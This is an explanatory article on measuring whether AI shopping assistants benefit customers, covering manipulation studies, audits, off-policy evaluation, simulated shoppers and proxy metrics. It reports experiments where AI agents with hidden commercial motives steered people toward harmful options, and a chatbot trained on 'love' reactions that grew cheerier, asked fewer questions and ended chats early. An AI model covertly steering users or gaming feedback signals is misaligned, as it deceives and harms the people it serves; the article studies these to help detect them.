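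In this experiment, 61% of people noticed that the assistant was trying to influence them, far more than in the book experiment, perhaps because there were only two products to compare. The effect was smaller among those who noticed, but still significant. The purchases were hypothetical, and Werner and colleagues didn't measure whether either product suited people better, so we know how many choices changed but not whether the changes left people worse off.

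*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring harm. Its 233 participants considered invented situations, each with one good option and three harmful ones. In the financial situations, the harmful options included products that people didn't need. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI agent and rated them again. When the agent had a hidden motive to promote a harmful option, people switched to a harmful option in about 61% of financial cases, compared with 28% or 36% (the paper gives both figures) when the agent was neutral.

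Most people still found the agents with hidden motives helpful. In the financial situations, the share was 87% for the basic version and 79% for a version that also used known psychological tactics, compared with 97.5% for the neutral agent. A company with no neutral agent for comparison might consider 87% a good result. The extra tactics made little difference to how often people switched to harmful options, which suggests that giving an agent the wrong goal is enough to steer people toward them.

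### What an audit could miss

Searching transcripts for manipulative language may not replace experiments on shoppers, because an assistant can be very good at steering without using such language. Akbulut and colleagues tested whether manipulative language predicts influence, using Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people. In conversations about public policy, the model used manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt in 30.3% of its replies when told to, and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal. The two versions didn't differ significantly in how often they changed people's opinions.

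An assistant can also steer shoppers through the questions it asks. If the promoting assistant asks about comfort and sound but never about budget, shoppers may talk themselves into buying P. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) simulates this with invented products and preferences, and warns against drawing any conclusion about real consumers' welfare. If the assistant changed its questions to suit the sponsor, randomising the commission would detect the influence, because the audit measures what people choose and doesn't rely on spotting the tactic.

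The audit could miss a bias that the assistant learned during training. Suppose a shop trained its assistant on past sales and rewarded it for profit. The assistant might learn to recommend P and keep doing so when an auditor moved the commission to F for a week. The audit would then measure a steering effect of zero, even though the assistant favours P only because P used to pay more. To detect this, the shop would have to train separate versions with different commissions, or compare the assistant with one trained to satisfy customers.

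An assistant might steer less if it chose a product before learning the commission on each one. *Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) found that human advisers were more likely to give biased advice when they learned about their commission before evaluating two investments rather than afterwards. This may be because people want to keep seeing themselves as honest. That motive may not apply to a language model, but an auditor could easily test an assistant with both orders.

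The persuasive chatbot also differs from current products as the companies describe them. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that the large platforms' own documents describe labelled advertisements visually separate from the assistant's answers, and that Anthropic says Claude will carry no advertising. *Monetizing Intelligence* notes that Microsoft and OpenAI both say sponsors should not influence ordinary answers. An audit could check that promise by randomly changing the sponsors and seeing whether the unsponsored part of the answer changes too.

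Outsiders can't reassign a company's commissions, but they can ask the same questions before and after a sponsorship begins. Other things may also change in that time. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that assistants often name different products when someone repeats a question, so outsiders would have to repeat each question many times on the public website to tell a sponsor's influence from ordinary variation.

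Auditors should also monitor products outside the audit. In an earlier version of the insurance study, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) found that when agents had to disclose their commission on one product, they instead recommended others that also paid high commissions but had no disclosure rule.

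## Estimating benefit from logs and simulated users

Trials and audits take weeks, and they expose shoppers to whatever the evaluator is testing. A shop that wants to change its assistant can first learn what it can from conversations it has already recorded. An assistant's policy is the rule it uses to decide what to recommend. Off-policy evaluation uses conversations recorded under one policy to estimate how another would have performed.

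### Weighting old conversations

Each record needs four pieces of information. In the standard setting, which Takehi, Asami and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward*, set out, they are:

- the context, x: what the assistant knew about the shopper when it made its choice
- the action, a: what it recommended
- the probability, π₀(a | x), that the old policy would recommend that product in that context
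- the reward, r: a number for how things turned out.

Suppose 1,000 headphone shoppers, with the three groups in the same proportions as before, talk to an assistant that picks a product at random. In 80% of conversations it recommends P in the same way as the promoting assistant would, and in the other 20% it recommends F in the same way as the plain one would. A month later the shop measures every shopper's gain (value minus price) without error. The gain averages $1 in the 800 conversations about P and $22 in the 200 about F, so the average over the whole log is $5.20.

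The shop wants to know what would happen if the assistant always recommended F. The usual tool is the inverse-propensity estimator ("propensity" is another word for the probability of an action):

estimated value = (1 ÷ n) × sum of w_i × r_i

w_i = π(a_i | x_i) ÷ π₀(a_i | x_i)

Here n is the number of records, r_i is the reward in record i, and π is the new policy. The weight w_i is the new policy's probability of making the recommendation in record i, divided by the old policy's probability of making it. Conversations about F get a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5, because each one stands in for five shoppers who would hear about F under the new policy. Conversations about P get a weight of 0. The estimate is 200 × 5 × $22 ÷ 1,000, or $22.

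The shop can run the same calculation with revenue as the reward.

| Reward | Average in the log | Always recommend F | Always recommend P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value minus price | $5.20 | $22 | $1 |
| Revenue | $58.80 | $42 | $63 |

Always recommending F is much better than the current policy by the first measure and much worse by the second, and both estimates are correct. Off-policy evaluation estimates whatever reward the evaluator chooses. A shop whose logs contain only sales can't use it to find out whether shoppers benefited, however carefully it weights the data.

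In this example the shop could have averaged the F conversations, but that doesn't work when the assistant recommends F more often to some groups than others. Suppose it had recommended F to 10% of group 1, 20% of group 2 and a third of group 3. The 200 F conversations would average only $14, because half of them would be with people who never buy. Weighting group 1's conversations by 10, group 2's by 5 and group 3's by 3 brings the estimate back to $22. The weights will be wrong if the assistant based its choice on something the shop didn't record.

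Large weights also make the estimate noisy. With these 1,000 records, the $22 has a margin of error of about $3.60, compared with $1 if 1,000 people had used the new assistant. Some of the noise comes from chance variation in how often the old assistant recommended F. If it had done so 220 times instead of 200, the formula would give $24.20. The self-normalised version of the formula, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n, removes this error and cuts the margin to about $2.30.

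### Adding a prediction

Another approach is to train a model on the log to predict the reward, then ask it what would happen under the new policy. This is the direct method, and it is only as good as the model. The doubly robust estimator starts with the model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it:

estimated value = (1 ÷ n) × sum of [q̂(x_i, π) + w_i × (r_i − q̂(x_i, a_i))]

The term q̂(x_i, a_i) is the predicted reward for what the assistant recommended, and q̂(x_i, π) is the predicted reward for what the new policy would recommend to the same person. The difference r_i − q̂(x_i, a_i) is the model's error on that record.

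If the model predicts an average gain of $18 from F, it is $4 too low. The correction is 200 × 5 × $4 ÷ 1,000 = $4, so the estimate is $18 + $4 = $22. The table shows what happens if the shop has also wrongly recorded that the assistant recommended F 25% of the time.

| Estimator | Right probability (20%) | Wrong probability (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity | $22 | $17.60 |
| Doubly robust, model predicts $22 | $22 | $22 |
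| Doubly robust, model predicts $18 | $22 | $21.20 |

The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right if either the model or the probability is right. When both are wrong, it is off by 80 cents in this example, but the error could be large in other cases.

### Replies that never come up twice

The headphone assistant had two possible actions, but an assistant that writes its own replies has an almost unlimited number and will rarely write the same one twice. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its words, so small differences between two assistants compound quickly. If the new assistant is 5% more likely than the old one to choose each word of a 100-word reply, the reply's weight is 1.05 to the power of 100, or about 132. If it is 5% less likely, the weight is about 0.006.

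Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested how badly this damages the estimates. They took 4,961 questions that people had asked chatbots on the site Chatbot Arena, and used one assistant's replies as a log from which to evaluate others. Self-normalised weighting ranked pairs of assistants correctly 38% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The trouble was partly with the probabilities. Landesberg and Narayan calculated them afterwards, by feeding each reply back through the model. When they evaluated a copy of the logging assistant, every weight should have been 1. A common check is the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted records that would be about as informative:

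effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

It is 200 for the always-F policy, as expected. It should have been 100% of the log for the copy, but it was 26%.

Evening out the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the log to over 80%, but the rankings were still no better than chance (47%). The old assistant had rarely written the kind of reply that the new ones write, and reweighting cannot make up for the missing records. An estimate can therefore be untrustworthy even when the effective sample size is large.

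One remedy is to evaluate a few broad choices and ignore the wording. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) did this with an AI health coach. It reduced each reply to which tool the coach used, if any (web search, code or email), and whether the answer was short or detailed. That leaves eight possible actions, few enough for the same ones to recur. This approach assumes that the new coach would write its short answers just as well as the old one did. In the headphones example, it would assume that a new assistant would explain F as clearly as the old one.

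Seven students used the coach and rated 280 of its replies. Ozolcer and Bae estimated that always using a tool would score 0.304 on their overall measure, compared with 0.044 for never using one. But never using a tool did slightly better on estimated satisfaction and on an unweighted score for tool success and engagement. The ranking changed because the overall measure weighted these components differently for different users.

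The average also hid differences between users. For people with low health literacy and high confidence in themselves, always using a tool did worse than never using one on both satisfaction and the unweighted score. With only seven people divided into four types, one unusual student could easily explain this result, but a shop with more data should also compare results by user type.

Another remedy matches replies by meaning. "F sounds the same and costs $30 less" and "Save $30 and get F, you won't hear a difference" use different words but give much the same advice. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) turns each question and reply into a list of numbers, so that similar meanings lie close together. It gives old replies more weight when they lie close to what the new assistant writes, and uses these weights in place of w_i in a formula much like the doubly robust one. This method needs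 no probabilities, and it had smaller errors than the usual estimators in the paper's tests.

The method used by Xiang and colleagues depends on similar replies having similar results. Two replies that differ only in whether they name F or P might count as very similar, although one is worth $21 more to the average shopper. The method estimates how human raters would score the new replies, which is quite different from how well a purchase turned out.

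Landesberg and Narayan's own solution is to set aside the old replies and have each new assistant answer the old questions. An AI judge scores the answers, and they adjust its scores using a small sample of more trustworthy ratings. This ranked pairs of assistants correctly 94% of the time on average. Their "true" ratings came from GPT-5, though, so the test shows that a cheap AI judge's scores can be adjusted to match an expensive one's. Each new reply also answers only the logged question, and nobody knows what the shopper would have said next.

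### When one turn changes the next

If an assistant opens by asking about comfort, the shopper talks about comfort, and the rest of the conversation builds on that. A new policy that opened by asking about budget would get different answers, so we can't judge its later turns from conversations that opened with comfort.

The exact correction weights a reward at turn t by the product w_1 × w_2 × … × w_t, which covers everything the assistant had done up to then. Suppose the old assistant had a 20% chance at each of three turns of doing what the new one would do. Only about 8 conversations in 1,000 would match at all three turns, and each would have a weight of 125. Over five turns, about one in 3,000 would match.

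Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, faced this problem with music recommendations, where a listener reacts to one track before getting the next. They used a doubly robust estimator for sequences, which predicts the rest of the session at each step and so depends less on the weights. They didn't have the old system's probabilities and had to estimate them with a model. An error in one step's probability then carries over into the weight of every later step. (Their reward was a "like" plus a tenth of the share of the track that the person heard, so even a perfect estimate would have concerned listening, and not whether the listener was better off.)

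A simpler method treats each turn as a separate decision. Ozolcer and Bae use this method and make no claim about the long-term value of a policy. For a shopping assistant, this method would miss any harm that builds up gradually, such as a series of questions that steers someone towards P.

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) explains that an evaluator can avoid importance weights by training a model on the old records and using it to simulate what would happen under the new policy. This requires the model to predict correctly how people would respond to things the old assistant never did.

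### What the log leaves out

Many shops never record the probability of a recommendation. They can estimate it from the log, but this introduces the errors described above. Saving the probability when the assistant makes its choice is much easier.

Recording the probability of each recommendation doesn't help if the old assistant always recommended product P. The probability of recommending product F is then zero, so its weight would require dividing by zero, and the log has no information about F. A prediction model will still produce an estimate for F, but only from data on other products. The same goes for headphones that the shop didn't stock at the time. The remedy is to have the assistant, in a small share of conversations, choose at random among products that all meet the shopper's needs.

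The headphone log also has no data on shoppers who went without the assistant. It can show that always recommending F would leave shoppers $16.80 better off than the current policy does, but it can't show the $6 gain over having no assistant. To measure that gain, the shop would have to withhold the assistant from some people at random.

### Outcomes that arrive late or from a few people

When using returns to measure benefit, the evaluator should count only orders whose return window has closed. Buyers have had little time to return headphones they bought yesterday, so if the evaluator counts every unreturned order as kept, the most recent policy will look best.

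Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, offer a set of checks for this kind of delay. They work for the online marketplace Thumbtack, which was choosing among about five phone notifications to send to each customer and had to wait 30 days to see who bought something. Before trusting any estimate, they ask five questions in order:

1. Does a policy that raises the quick reward also raise the late outcome?
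2. Does choosing a message for each person do better than sending everyone the best one?
3. Does the reward arrive often enough for the system to learn from it?
4. Are the margins of error right, and are there enough matching records?
5. How long will it take to get a trustworthy result?

The second question is needed because comparing a personalised policy with random choice can make personalisation look useful when it isn't. In a simulation where everyone responded to the messages in the same way, so that personalisation could not help, a personalised policy still did 11.6% better than choosing at random because it favoured the better messages.

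Lee and colleagues assume that the company sent messages at random with known probabilities. Even then, if five messages were equally likely, a new policy's choice would match the message actually sent in only about a fifth of the records. An estimate can also have a narrow margin of error and still be wrong. In public data from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, the true click rate of a policy was 0.420%, but the direct method put it between 0.438% and 0.474%. The weighting methods gave ranges about 20 times as wide, which included the true rate.

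The fifth question sets a minimum wait. If a shop needs two weeks to collect enough conversations and surveys people a month after they buy, a full result takes at least six weeks. More customers would shorten the two weeks but not the month. Lee and colleagues don't treat passing the checks as proof that a policy works. When Thumbtack later ran a live test with a reward chosen this way, the overall business result didn't improve, and they attribute this to the messages being too similar.

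Some outcomes are missing because most people ignore surveys. Takehi and colleagues handle this by weighting each answer by one over the probability of receiving it. If the shop surveys the 200 shoppers who heard about F, it would weight each answer it receives this way.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers surveyed | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Replies | 40 | 15 | 6 |
| Gain per person | $40 | $20 | $0 |
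| Weight per reply | 2 | 4 | 10 |

The 61 replies average $31.15, because the people who gained most replied most often. The weighted average is $22 again. Weighting assumes that the chance of replying depends only on the recorded context. If people who regret a purchase are less likely to reply than others in their group, the estimate will still be too high. It will also be wrong if the recommendation itself affects who replies.

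Throwing away everyone who didn't reply wastes information, since the shop knows other things about them, such as whether they have asked about a return. Takehi and colleagues use these early signals to fill in the gaps. Their aim is to train a better policy, but the same steps can estimate the value of one. Suppose a model predicts a $18 gain from F using the context alone. For the 200 people who heard about F, the early signals raise the average prediction to $20. A random half of them answer the survey and report $22. The estimate for always recommending F is then:

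$18 + (200 × 5 × $2) ÷ 1,000 + (100 × 5 × 2 × $2) ÷ 1,000 = $22

The second term updates the prediction using the early signals, and the third corrects it using the survey. The third term has an extra factor of 2 because only half of those surveyed replied. If the signals are informative, this estimate is less noisy than one based on survey replies alone. Using only the signals would have given an estimate of $20, and the shop wouldn't have known that this was too low.

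### Simulated shoppers

If the shop has no suitable records, it can have a language model play the shopper. *RecUserSim* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that Huawei used to develop a food assistant. The simulator randomly generates a profile with tastes, habits and a way of speaking, then chats with the assistant. A language model rates each recommendation from 1 to 5 by how well it fits the profile, and adjusts the score for the simulated user's tendencies. A restaurant that fits moderately well might get a 3, or a 4 if the profile describes someone who likes trying new places. No real person eats the food, so the ratings don't measure whether a recommendation helped anyone.

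*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated shoppers with real ones. Forty people used Amazon's assistant, Rufus, for two shopping tasks each, such as finding a jacket under $200 for a group hike. The researchers then gave an AI agent each person's background, shopping habits and personality, and had it do the same tasks.

| | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to Rufus per session | 1.9 | 2.1 |
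| Recommended products opened | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Suggested questions used | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Satisfaction with the product, out of 5 | 4.5 | 3.97 |

The agents' decisions on whether to buy matched people's with an F1 score of 0.9 out of 1, but every person chose something, so an agent that always bought would have scored 1. Agent and person chose the same product in only 1.3% of cases. That is a strict test, since two monitors can be equally good, but the routes they took also differed, with an average similarity of 0.11 out of 1. The agents rarely mentioned problems, while one person complained that Rufus had got their gender wrong and shown them the wrong clothes.

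The simulated users in that study were less satisfied than people, but simulated users can also be too generous. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play airline or shop customers with the same AI agent on the same 165 tasks. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers were more polite, gave more of the necessary details at the start, and complained less when something went wrong. GPT-5.1 also rated the conversations higher overall than people did. Because simulated ratings can be too high or too low, an evaluator can't correct them by a fixed amount.

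More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. In a small test, Zhou and colleagues told a model how simulated customers differ from people and asked it to act more like a person, but its overall resemblance to people got worse. The errors also vary between groups of customers. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A shop that relied on simulated users might not notice that its assistant served these customers badly.

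Simulated users might still rank assistants correctly even if their scores are inaccurate. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (Bernard and Balog, 2025) tested this on nine systems that recommend films. It compared a ranking based on real users' satisfaction with one based on how many recommendations simulated users accepted relative to conversation length. The better of two simulators produced a ranking with a Kendall correlation of 0.37 with the real users' ranking, so it put roughly two-thirds of the pairs of systems in the same order as real users did, compared with half for guessing.

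Companies also use simulated customers to predict the results of experiments. *SimGym* (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026) reports that for 77% of Shopify's design changes to online shops, simulated shoppers correctly predicted whether people would add more or fewer products to their baskets. Such a figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. At Amazon, Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, simulated 67 past marketing experiments and correctly predicted the direction of the effect 70% of the time. Always predicting an improvement would have been right 57% of the time, and the real experiments were so noisy that repeating one would have given the same direction only 69% of the time. Hut and Masoero conclude that their 70% isn't clear evidence that the simulation had learned anything about individual experiments.

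Their simulated customers also produced effects that were too large. Adjusting them to match customers' past behaviour reduced the squared error about 77-fold in 16 of the experiments. But most of the real effects were small, so shrinking the predictions would have reduced the error even if they contained no information about which design was better.

### Why a simulated shopper can't report an outcome

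All these comparisons concern what people do or say during a shopping session. Even the real shoppers in Sun and colleagues' study only put products in a basket, so their rating of 4.5 out of 5 reflects how they expected a jacket to perform, not how it held up in the rain. A simulated shopper never uses the product. Whether headphones hurt after an hour depends on the shape of the wearer's head, but a language model playing the owner has only a written profile and what it has learned about the product from other people.

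If the evaluator writes into the profile that F is worth $100 to this shopper, the simulation will find a $40 gain, but that gain follows from the value the evaluator chose. If the profile doesn't include a value, the model has to estimate one, perhaps from reviews. The estimate may be good for the average buyer, and the shop can improve it by comparing it with what real buyers report. The evidence about benefit then comes from those buyers, and the simulation extends it to people who resemble them.

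Simulated shoppers are more useful for finding faults that show up in a transcript. A shop can give thousands of them a $70 budget and count how often the assistant recommends P, or have them ask for the cheapest wireless pair in a hundred ways and check whether F ever comes up. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons like these, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking of the assistants stays the same.

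## Testing a cheap measure against the benefit it stands for

A shop that changes its assistant every week can't run a randomised trial and a follow-up survey each time, so it will usually judge the changes by a proxy, a quick or cheap measure used in place of the outcome that matters. Conversion, returns and end-of-chat ratings can serve as proxies for benefit. To find out whether one of them works, someone has to measure both it and the benefit in at least a few experiments.

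### Predicting who gains and predicting what helps

A proxy can predict which people are better off without showing which assistant helps them more. With no assistant, the 40 headphone shoppers who buy F gain $40 each, and the 60 who buy nothing gain nothing. In these records, buying predicts gain perfectly, so an analyst might conclude that each purchase is worth $40 to the shopper. Both assistants raise conversion by 30 percentage points, so the analyst would expect each to benefit shoppers by an average of $12 (0.30 × $40).

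| | Change in conversion | Predicted benefit | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant | +30 points | +$12 | +$6 |
| Promoting assistant | +30 points | +$12 | −$15 |

Doctors made a similar mistake in the 1980s. Heart-attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. When a US trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, more patients died on the drugs.

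A correlation across people can change direction depending on how it is calculated. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, looked for early signs that occasional users of Pinterest, an image-sharing site, would become regular ones. People who clicked more than usual were more likely to become regular users, but after the researchers adjusted for how many images people had seen, they were less likely to. Saving images was a good sign with or without the adjustment. The outcome being predicted was continued use of Pinterest, which may or may not be good for the user.

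### Prentice's criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for medical proxies, or surrogates, in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A surrogate should give a valid test of whether a treatment has any effect on the true outcome. In practice this requires that once we know someone's surrogate, knowing which treatment they had tells us nothing more about their outcome:

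Y ⊥ W | S, X

Y is the true outcome, W is the treatment, S is the surrogate and X is what we knew about the person beforehand. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "given".

For the headphone shoppers, W is which assistant they had (if any), S is whether they bought, and Y is their gain. The average buyer gains $40 with no assistant, $31.43 with the plain one and $1.43 with the promoting one. Even among buyers, the average gain varies widely by assistant, so buying fails the criterion.

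Prentice's criterion fails with the promoting assistant because the assistant also changes which pair people buy. The plain assistant helps people only by getting them to buy F, but the criterion still fails because the added buyers come from group 2, who value headphones less than group 1 does. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how the criterion can fail when a hidden trait affects both the proxy and the outcome, even if the treatment works entirely through the proxy. The result is often an overestimate, like the $12 predicted for the plain assistant instead of $6.

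The criterion is also hard to verify. Molenberghs et al. (2002) add that it is equivalent to Prentice's definition of a surrogate only when the outcome has two possible values, such as alive or dead.

### The surrogate index

One proxy will rarely capture everything an assistant does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. They start with old records that contain both the proxies and the long-term outcome, and use them to predict the outcome:

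μ(s, x) = average of Y among people in the old records with proxies s and characteristics x

This prediction is the surrogate index. They then calculate it for everyone in a new experiment, where the long-term outcome isn't yet known. If the experiment assigned people at random, the estimated effect is:

average μ with the treatment − average μ without it

The analyst who predicted a $12 benefit was using a surrogate index with one proxy. The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

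- Unconfoundedness: assignment in the new experiment is random, or as good as random among people with the same characteristics.
- Surrogacy: the proxies meet Prentice's criterion.
- Comparability: people with the same proxies and characteristics have the same range of outcomes in the old records and the new experiment.

The old records must also cover the situations that arise in the new experiment. If nobody in them bought P, they can't show how much P's buyers gain.

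Adding proxies can make surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of using clicks on advertisements to predict sales. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were probably more likely to buy. But a new advertisement with a misleading headline can attract clicks from people with no interest in the product, so clicks alone would overstate its effect on sales. Adding the time people spend on the seller's site as a second proxy should reduce the error.

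Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training experiment at four places in California. They set aside the long-term results for one place, Riverside, and used the other three to learn how early employment predicted later employment. With six quarters of data, they could estimate the programme's effect over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than the direct measurement's. Having a job isn't the same as being better off, but it is closer to the participants' interests than most business measures. The researchers suggest building a library of surrogate indices that have predicted long-term results correctly. A library for shopping advice would need studies that measured benefit.

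Nobody can check these assumptions using only the old records and the new experiment's proxies, because the experiment doesn't measure the true outcome. The assumptions are also harder to satisfy when an assistant keeps advising the same customer. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (Nam, Nie and colleagues, 2024) points out that two policies can behave identically until the last step and then produce very different results. For example, an assistant might give honest advice about coffee for months and then recommend a pension because it pays commission. Early measurements couldn't distinguish it from an assistant that stayed honest.

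### What companies have tested

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,098 versions of Netflix's recommendation system from 200 experiments. It used an outcome's first 14 days to predict its average over 63 days. This prediction, called the surrogate index, led to the same conclusion as the 63-day result (a significant rise, a significant fall or neither) about 95% of the time.

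That agreement is weaker evidence for the proxy than it appears. About 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so a proxy that never showed a significant effect would have agreed about 79% of the time. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, so the two measures are not independent.

Of the versions that would have been launched based on the index, 79% also had a significant gain at 63 days. These launches would have included 65% of all the versions with such a gain and none with a significant loss. Zhang and colleagues argue that Netflix could make up for the missed gains by running about 53% more experiments, since each would take two weeks instead of two months. But the target was an unnamed daily measure of Netflix members, and the study didn't test whether they were better off.

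A company can also choose its proxy by looking at which ones worked in past experiments. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, did this with 307 experiments on a recommendation system. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

quality = correlation between the true effects ÷ √(1 + noise ÷ variation)

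Noise is the variance of the random error in the proxy's measured effect, and it shrinks as the experiment grows. Variation is how much the proxy's true effect differs between experiments. The best choice of proxy depends on the size of the experiment, and two invented proxies show why.

| Proxy | Correlation between true effects | Noise ÷ variation | Quality | Quality with ten times as many people |
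|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey after a month | 0.9 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Rating at the end of the chat | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The rating is slightly better in the small experiment because it is less noisy. In the large one, the survey is much better.

Tripuraneni and colleagues' best combination of proxies had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single proxy. If the effects follow bell curves centred on zero, the chance that a proxy's measured effect has the right sign is:

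1/2 + arcsin(quality) ÷ π

A proxy with a quality of 0.30 gets the sign of the effect right in about 60% of experiments, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. That figure includes experiments where the effect is too small for a wrong sign to matter much. The target was again the company's own long-term measure, although experts had chosen the proxies for their relevance to user satisfaction.

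A proxy can look much better than it is when the same people supply both measurements. If more keen shoppers end up in one group, its conversion and satisfaction will both be higher even if the assistant has no effect. In simulated data, Tripuraneni and colleagues set the correlation between the true effects on the two measures at 0.2 and the correlation between the random errors at 0.7. When the errors have twice the variance of the true effects, the measured effects correlate at (0.2 + 2 × 0.7) ÷ 3, or 0.53.

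In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. Most thought it rare for a change to have opposite effects in the short and long run, but the experts named three areas where it is more common: content quality, pricing, and aggressive attempts to make money from online game players. Facebook, for instance, gave a random group of users fewer safeguards against clickbait and low-quality advertising pages. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

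These exceptions are worrying for anyone evaluating a shopping assistant with a sales incentive, because the incentive affects the quality of its advice and the prices people pay. A proxy that worked for ordinary changes to a website might fail on the changes that put customers most at risk. The workshop's experts also discussed outcomes that matter to platforms, so even their successful proxies may not have predicted whether customers benefited.

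### Whether customers come back

Repeat purchases are a business measure too, but they partly reflect what customers think after using a product. In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), the economists Nosko and Tadelis used them to judge sellers on eBay. Ordinary ratings were little help, because over 99% of the average seller's ratings were positive. Many unhappy buyers left no rating, so Nosko and Tadelis divided each seller's positive ratings by the seller's total sales, which counts a missing rating against the seller. People who bought from sellers with higher scores were more likely to buy on eBay again.

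Those buyers might have differed in other ways, so eBay ran an experiment that moved higher-scoring sellers up the search results for a random group of buyers. The buyers in this group were also more likely to return. Acting on the score therefore changed what buyers did later, rather than only identifying satisfied customers.

Suppose the headphone shoppers return to the shop only if they believe they gained from a purchase. Of every 100 shoppers, 40 return after shopping with no assistant, 70 after using the plain one and 40 after using the promoting one. Unlike conversion, the return rate differs between the two assistants. But it makes the promoting assistant look harmless, because the shoppers in group 1 don't know they could have saved $30.

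People may also return out of habit or because they have nowhere else to shop. Someone with a good pair of headphones may not need another for years, so repeat purchases are a more useful measure for coffee than for headphones.

### When the proxy becomes the target

People using Meta's chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, which Meta calls a "love" reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would get one. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta released, the correlation between the model's average predicted score and the rate at which users gave hearts was 0.95.

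This is strong evidence that the model predicts hearts, but it doesn't establish that hearts measure benefit. The researchers treated hearts as a sign of satisfaction, partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. That link was only a correlation across people, and continued use is another business measure. Only about one message in 1,000 got a heart, and those messages were often cheerful replies at the end of a conversation. The researchers acknowledge that the model mainly captures positive tone, and it was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

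None of the ten versions had been trained to attract hearts. Han and colleagues then trained two versions to do so and tested them on randomly assigned users.

| Weight given to hearts in training | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| High | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score came from a separate model trained on expert judgements. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart, and the version that weighted hearts most heavily sometimes said goodbye before the user had finished. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. A shopping assistant that asks so few questions might be pleasant to talk to but never find out that the shopper has only $70 to spend.

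Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. For example, cheerful replies may also tend to be useful until someone rewards cheerfulness. A participant in the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues gave another example. If activity after seven days has predicted activity after 60 days, a team can raise the seven-day figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but this may not raise the 60-day figure.

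A company can reduce this risk by continuing to collect the outcome that takes longer to measure. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes Spotify's system for recommending new podcasts, which uses early listening as an imperfect clue to how much people will listen over 60 days and updates its estimate as more days of data arrive. The system still predicts listening, not benefit, but a shop could use the same approach with a survey that asks customers whether they benefited.

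### A validation study

None of these company studies compared a proxy with what people gained. The following study would do that for a shopping assistant.

1. **Choose a reference measure of benefit.** For headphones, this could be what the product is worth to each person after a month, minus the price, with non-buyers counted as gaining nothing. Every proxy will be judged against this measure, so researchers should fix it before they see any results. They should also check it on a product where the best choice is known.
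2. **Randomly assign several assistants.** Include one with a sales incentive and a group with no assistant. A company's past experiments are a poor substitute because, as Sigerson and colleagues note, teams usually stop obviously bad ones early. A study with only well-meaning assistants could make conversion look like an excellent proxy.
3. **Follow up everyone.** Survey buyers and non-buyers on the same date, with the same questions. Include people who bought from another shop.
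4. **Compare effects.** For each assistant, calculate how much it changed the proxy and how much it changed benefit, both relative to no assistant. To avoid the problem of shared random error, measure the proxy in one random half of each group and benefit in the other half.
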